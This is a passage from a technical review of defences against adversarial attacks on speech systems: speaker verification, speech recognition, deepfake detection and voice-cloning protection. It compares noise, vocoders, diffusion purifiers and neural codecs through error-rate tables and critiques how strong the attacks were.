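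The paper calls this defence randomised smoothing, but the defence classifies only one noisy copy because using more brought no improvement. It therefore carries no guarantee. A tester who averaged over 20 or more noise draws per step, for several hundred steps, could easily measure much less than 97.7%.

### From naming a speaker to checking a claim

The same defences do much worse at speaker verification. Joshi and colleagues tested the vocoder on 37,000 pairs of recordings from VoxCeleb1, using exact gradients throughout. The figures are equal error rates in per cent.

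| Attack | No defence | Vocoder | Noise, then vocoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2.20 | 3.08 | 21.29 |
| BIM, cap 0.0001 | 48.89 | 23.98 | 22.28 |
| BIM, cap 0.001 | 50.00 | 50.00 | 27.89 |
| BIM, cap 0.01 | 50.00 | 50.00 | 49.48 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 50.00 | 41.97 | 21.23 |

The vocoder halves the error rate at the smallest cap but has no effect at the larger ones. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 makes the system more stable, but its error rate is then about 21% even without an attack. At that error rate, a bank using the system would reject about one in five genuine customers and accept about one in five impostors.

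Identification lost little accuracy under even louder noise, probably because the network chose among 40 voices it had already learned. A verifier has to compare voices it may never have heard, and it needs finer details that the noise hides.

### Is the diffusion model needed?

On spoken commands, AudioPure's robust accuracy of 84% was measured using the flawed adjoint gradient. Bai and colleagues have since tested AudioPure on speaker verification, with 2,000 genuine and 2,000 impostor trials from VoxCeleb1. Their attacks could change the amplitude of each sample by up to 30 steps of 16-bit audio, or about 0.0009 on a scale from −1 to 1.

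Their finding that the added noise provides most of AudioPure's protection comes from these results, with one noising step and a 50-step attack on the bare verifier:

| Version | Clean EER | Attacked EER | Real-time factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| no defence | 1.25% | 69.35% | – |
| noise and denoising | 2.90% | 3.85% | 0.078 |
| noise only | 2.80% | 4.05% | 0.007 |
| neither, but the same slight reduction in volume | 1.25% | 69.35% | 0.007 |

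The real-time factor is processing time divided by the length of the recording. The denoiser lowered the error rate under attack by 0.2 percentage points, or about four trials in each group of 2,000, and made the system eleven times slower. With two or three noising steps, the results with and without the denoiser were again close, and the clean error rate rose to between 4% and 6.4%.

One noising step adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.01, roughly eleven times the attacker's cap. Joshi and colleagues found a similar ratio, ten, on a different task and network.

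### A network that predicts the noise

If the noise does most of the work, a designer could try to choose better noise. Bai and colleagues trained a network, the Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor, to produce a pattern for each recording. The defence mixes this pattern with ordinary random noise in about equal parts and adds the mixture to the recording. During training, the verifier stays fixed, and the predictor learns by reducing

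$$L = \max\big(0,\, m - s(x,\hat{x})\big) + \max\big(0,\, m - s(x,\hat{x}_a)\big),$$

plus a small penalty for loud noise. Here $x$ is a clean recording, $\hat{x}$ its processed version, and $\hat{x}_a$ the processed version of an attacked copy. The function $s$ is the verifier's similarity score, and $m$ is 0.9 for the version that follows AudioPure's noising formula. The first term keeps the voice recognisable on clean recordings, and the second undoes the attack. Unlike AudioPure, the predictor needs adversarial examples for training.

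The next table compares this defence with others. All three error columns give EER in per cent. The third column again uses an attack on the verifier alone. In the fourth, the attacker computed gradients through both the verifier and the defence. Both attacks took 50 steps.

| Defence | Clean | Attack ignores the defence | Adaptive attack | Real-time factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.25 | 69.35 | 69.35 | – |
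| noise, standard deviation 0.005 | 2.20 | 4.75 | – | 0.006 |
| noise, standard deviation 0.01 | 2.95 | 3.80 | 41.60 | 0.006 |
| AudioPure, one step | 2.90 | 3.85 | 10.40 | 0.050 |
| DAP, a diffusion purifier without added noise | 1.65 | 28.15 | – | 0.072 |
| DAC, a neural codec | 1.70 | 18.85 | – | 0.017 |
| SpeechTokenizer, a neural codec | 2.50 | 9.85 | – | 0.018 |
| AcademiCodec, a neural codec | 5.35 | 8.65 | – | 0.017 |
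| noise predictor, one step | 1.75 | 4.45 | 11.15 | 0.014 |
| noise predictor, two steps | 2.40 | 4.10 | 9.35 | 0.014 |
| noise predictor, simple addition | 4.30 | 6.70 | 53.30 | 0.014 |

Against an attacker who ignores the defence, plain noise works as well as anything in the table. The predictor does better on clean speech, where its one-step version has an error rate of 1.75%, compared with 2.95% for plain noise at 0.01. The predictor also transferred well to three other verifiers that were not used in its training.

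In the adaptive column, the figure for plain noise rises from 3.80% to 41.60%, while the figure for AudioPure, which adds about the same amount of noise, rises only to 10.40%. If both adaptive figures are accurate, the denoiser contributes a great deal, and the finding that noise provides most of the protection holds only for attackers who ignore the defence.

The 10.40% is open to doubt, however, because Bai and colleagues also found that AudioPure distorts clean audiobook recordings almost as much as plain noise does. The speech was 14.93 decibels stronger than the distortion with AudioPure and 14.87 with plain noise, so by this measure the denoiser removes less than 2% of the distortion. The two defences also scored nearly the same on three other measures of quality and intelligibility.

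Two defences that pass almost the same sound to the verifier should be about equally easy to fool. The denoiser probably caused the gap by making the attacker's gradients worse. A tester could check this by trying the perturbations made against plain noise on AudioPure. The paper does not report that test or describe any averaging over random draws, so even the predictor's 9.35% is probably too optimistic.

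In another variant, Bai and colleagues trained a diffusion denoiser on the predictor's own noise, which made the cleaned speech sound much closer to the original but made the defence less robust. On attacked recordings, the ratio of speech to distortion rose from 13.1 to 21.1 decibels, but the error rate under the adaptive attack rose from 11.15% to 20.60%.

A large version of Whisper made errors on 3.88% of words in clean audiobook recordings, and on 3.20% after either plain noise or AudioPure was applied. The small improvement may be chance, but the results suggest that noise loud enough to impair a speaker verifier need not impair a good speech recogniser.

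### Neural codecs before a speech recogniser

For speech recognition, Prescott and colleagues compared three neural codecs (EnCodec, DAC and Mimi) with MP3 and Opus. They used the base versions of Whisper and wav2vec 2.0 on LibriSpeech recordings, each scaled to peak at full volume.

Without a defence, Whisper's word error rate was 5.25% on clean speech and 82.09% under a 100-step PGD attack with perturbations capped at 0.01. Random noise within the same cap raised the error rate only to 5.60%, so the direction of the perturbation matters far more than its size. wav2vec 2.0 was less affected, with its error rate rising from 3.94% to 23.23%. Part of that difference may come from how well each model's training loss works as an attack objective.

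The table shows word error rates in per cent. At a cap of 0.001, the attacker ignored the codec. At the two larger caps, the attacker ran the codec in the forward pass and treated its gradient as the identity, averaging over eight slightly jittered copies. In the row without a defence, the attacker used ordinary PGD at every cap.

| Processing | Whisper, 0.001 | Whisper, 0.005 | Whisper, 0.01 | wav2vec 2.0, 0.001 | wav2vec 2.0, 0.005 | wav2vec 2.0, 0.01 |
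|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 38.5 | 76.8 | 82.1 | 10.1 | 17.4 | 23.2 |
| MP3 | 19.6 | 59.2 | 104.7 | 17.5 | 21.5 | 24.2 |
| Opus | 19.2 | 21.9 | 32.6 | 16.7 | 21.9 | 29.9 |
| EnCodec, 6 codebooks | 10.5 | 7.1 | 11.2 | 5.7 | 6.9 | 10.0 |
| DAC, 6 codebooks | 11.1 | 7.0 | 8.7 | 6.3 | 5.7 | 7.8 |
| Mimi, 32 codebooks | 8.9 | 7.0 | 10.8 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 7.8 |

The neural codecs do far better than Opus at about the same bitrate, and better than MP3 at 8 kilobits per second, the lowest bitrate it supports. So heavy compression alone doesn't explain their success.

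With Whisper, all three codecs have lower error rates in the table under the adaptive attack at 0.005 than under the simple attack at 0.001. The error rate under the strongest possible attack cannot fall as the cap grows, so the identity gradient was evidently a poor substitute for a gradient through the codebooks.

Prescott and colleagues reached the same conclusion by tracking the attacker's loss, which hardly rose under the identity gradient but rose much further when they attacked with the smooth average over codebook entries. At a cap of 0.005, this quantisation-aware attack caused many more errors than the identity-gradient attack, especially when the codec used a small or moderate number of codebooks.

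The quantisation-aware attack changes the advice on how many codebooks to keep. Under the simple attack, several codecs did best with an intermediate number, as if moderate compression removed the perturbation but kept the words. Under the quantisation-aware attack, this optimum largely disappeared. In most combinations of codec and recogniser, the error rate levelled off or kept falling as the codec used more codebooks, though DAC with Whisper was an exception. Choosing the number from results under the simple attack would therefore tune the codec to an attacker who doesn't know about it.

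Even the stronger attack is probably not the strongest possible. Prescott and colleagues sharpened the average on the same schedule for every codec and depth, and say their results are not worst-case estimates.

The codecs' effect on unattacked speech seems modest. Clean recordings should be at least as easy to transcribe as attacked ones, so the error rates under the weakest attacks give a rough upper limit on the error rate for clean speech passed through a codec. That limit is about 7% for Whisper, compared with 5.25% without a codec, and about 5.2% for wav2vec 2.0 with Mimi, compared with 3.94%.

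The study has no adversarially trained recogniser to compare with, so it can't show whether a codec is better than retraining.

### When rebuilding removes the evidence

A deepfake detector relies on the small traces that speech synthesis leaves in a recording. A generative model that makes the recording more like natural speech may erase those traces along with the perturbation. In *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, Kayhan and Yan (2026) measured how serious this problem is for three detectors. They trained their diffusion model on spectrograms of both real and fake speech so that it would preserve the traces.

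Purifying every recording at a fixed strength still damaged detection on unattacked recordings, raising the equal error rate of the AASIST detector from 1.17% to 4.11%. The two other detectors showed similar losses. In development tests with AASIST, strengthening purification by raising the noise level from 160 to 280 on a scale of 1,000 increased the error rate from 1.9% to 6.3% on clean recordings and from 20.8% to 24.4% under attack. The error rate under attack rose because the purifier was removing the evidence of forgery faster than it removed the perturbation.

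Kayhan and Yan therefore purify only suspicious recordings:

1. Purify the recording lightly and note how far the detector's score for "real" falls.
2. If it falls by more than a threshold set on unattacked recordings, purify the original strongly and use the new score.
3. Otherwise, leave the recording as it was.

When attackers did not know about the defence, it cut AASIST's error rate under a PGD attack with perturbations capped at 0.005 from 61.92% to 4.25%. The clean error rate was 1.83%. Simple quantisation did slightly better under the same attack, at 4.08%, with the same clean error rate.

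They also ran an adaptive attack on the whole procedure, using the identity gradient, 20 steps and eight random draws per step. RawGAT-ST is another detector. The figures are again equal error rates in per cent.

| Defence | AASIST, clean | AASIST, attacked | RawGAT-ST, clean | RawGAT-ST, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.00 | 64.17 | 0.83 | 23.33 |
| quantisation | 3.33 | 16.67 | 0.83 | 20.00 |
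| band-pass filter | 1.67 | 23.33 | 1.67 | 14.17 |
| diffusion on every recording | 2.50 | 26.67 | 4.17 | 14.17 |
| diffusion on suspicious recordings | 0.00 | 25.00 | 0.83 | 13.33 |

On AASIST, quantisation had the lowest error rate under attack. On RawGAT-ST, selective diffusion had the lowest, but the test used only 120 real and 120 fake recordings, so a difference of 0.83 points is one recording in each group. The first step flagged only about a third of the attacked recordings, compared with over 90% when the attackers did not know about it.

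The clearest advantage of selective purification is that it leaves most clean recordings unchanged. Its robustness is less certain because the attack used only the identity gradient, and Kayhan and Yan warn that an attack with more steps or more draws might do better.

### Purified voices and cloning

Voice cloning experiments show how purification affects a speaker's identity. *De-AntiFake* measures how well purifiers remove the perturbations that some people add to their recordings to prevent cloning. The test uses 739 clones of 25 speakers' voices, made with six programs. In each case, at least one of two speaker verifiers had accepted the clone made from an unprotected recording.

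With AntiFake, one of three protection methods in the study, the verifiers accepted only about 16% of clones. Purification undid much of the protection, but its success varied. Averaged over all three methods, the two verifiers accepted these shares of clones:

| Purifier used before cloning | Verifier 1 | Verifier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| WavePurifier, a diffusion purifier for spectrograms | 41.9% | 39.4% |
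| AudioPure | 59.7% | 64.7% |
| AudioPure's method with a second, refining model | 71.1% | 81.8% |

Even after purification with AudioPure, more than a third of the clones still did not sound enough like the speaker. *De-AntiFake* traces this to the cloning programs' internal representations of voices, in which purification moved recordings away from their clean originals and brought different speakers closer together. Using few diffusion steps left some of the perturbation in place, while using many removed details that distinguish one voice from another.

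The refining model partly repairs this. It learns from pairs of clean recordings and their purified versions, with the sequence of speech sounds as a guide, so it needs a transcript. The speech sounds are a good guide because the protection targets the voice and leaves the words mostly intact. A speaker verifier could perhaps use the same repair, but the study didn't test this.

*De-AntiFake* also reports that protections designed with the purifier in mind failed against it. One verifier still accepted over 80% of clones from one cloning program. This failure is weak evidence that the purifier can't be beaten, because the protections used either the identity gradient or the adjoint method, and the adjoint version covered only the first of the two models.

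### Running costs

Most of these defences run faster than real time on a modern graphics card. On an L40S, Bai and colleagues processed a ten-second recording in 0.06 seconds with plain noise, 0.14 with the noise predictor, about 0.17 with a codec and 0.5 with AudioPure. These times include the verifier, which accounts for nearly all of the 0.06 seconds with plain noise.

AudioPure takes longer with more noising steps. On an older card, its real-time factor was 0.078 with one step, 0.133 with two and 0.212 with three. A version that chooses the number of steps for each recording had a factor of 1.085, so it could not keep up with live speech. It was also no more accurate than the fixed version.

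Selective purification for deepfake detection is much slower because it uses a large diffusion model designed for images. With AASIST on an RTX A6000 card, Kayhan and Yan measured an average of 8.2 seconds for an unattacked recording and 45.5 seconds for an attacked one. Every recording needs the light purification, which alone takes 6 seconds. An attacker could tie up the system by sending many recordings that trigger the strong purification, even if the detector caught every one.

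Of the defences from 2021, Defense-GAN is the slow one, because of its search, and adversarial training adds no running time at all.

Testing again accounts for more of the computation. Joshi and colleagues used eight graphics cards for their verification experiments and cut the test recordings to five seconds, so that the vocoder and the verifier would fit in memory together. Also to limit computation, Prescott and colleagues halved their test set for the adaptive attacks, and Kayhan and Yan reduced theirs from 1,200 recordings to 240.
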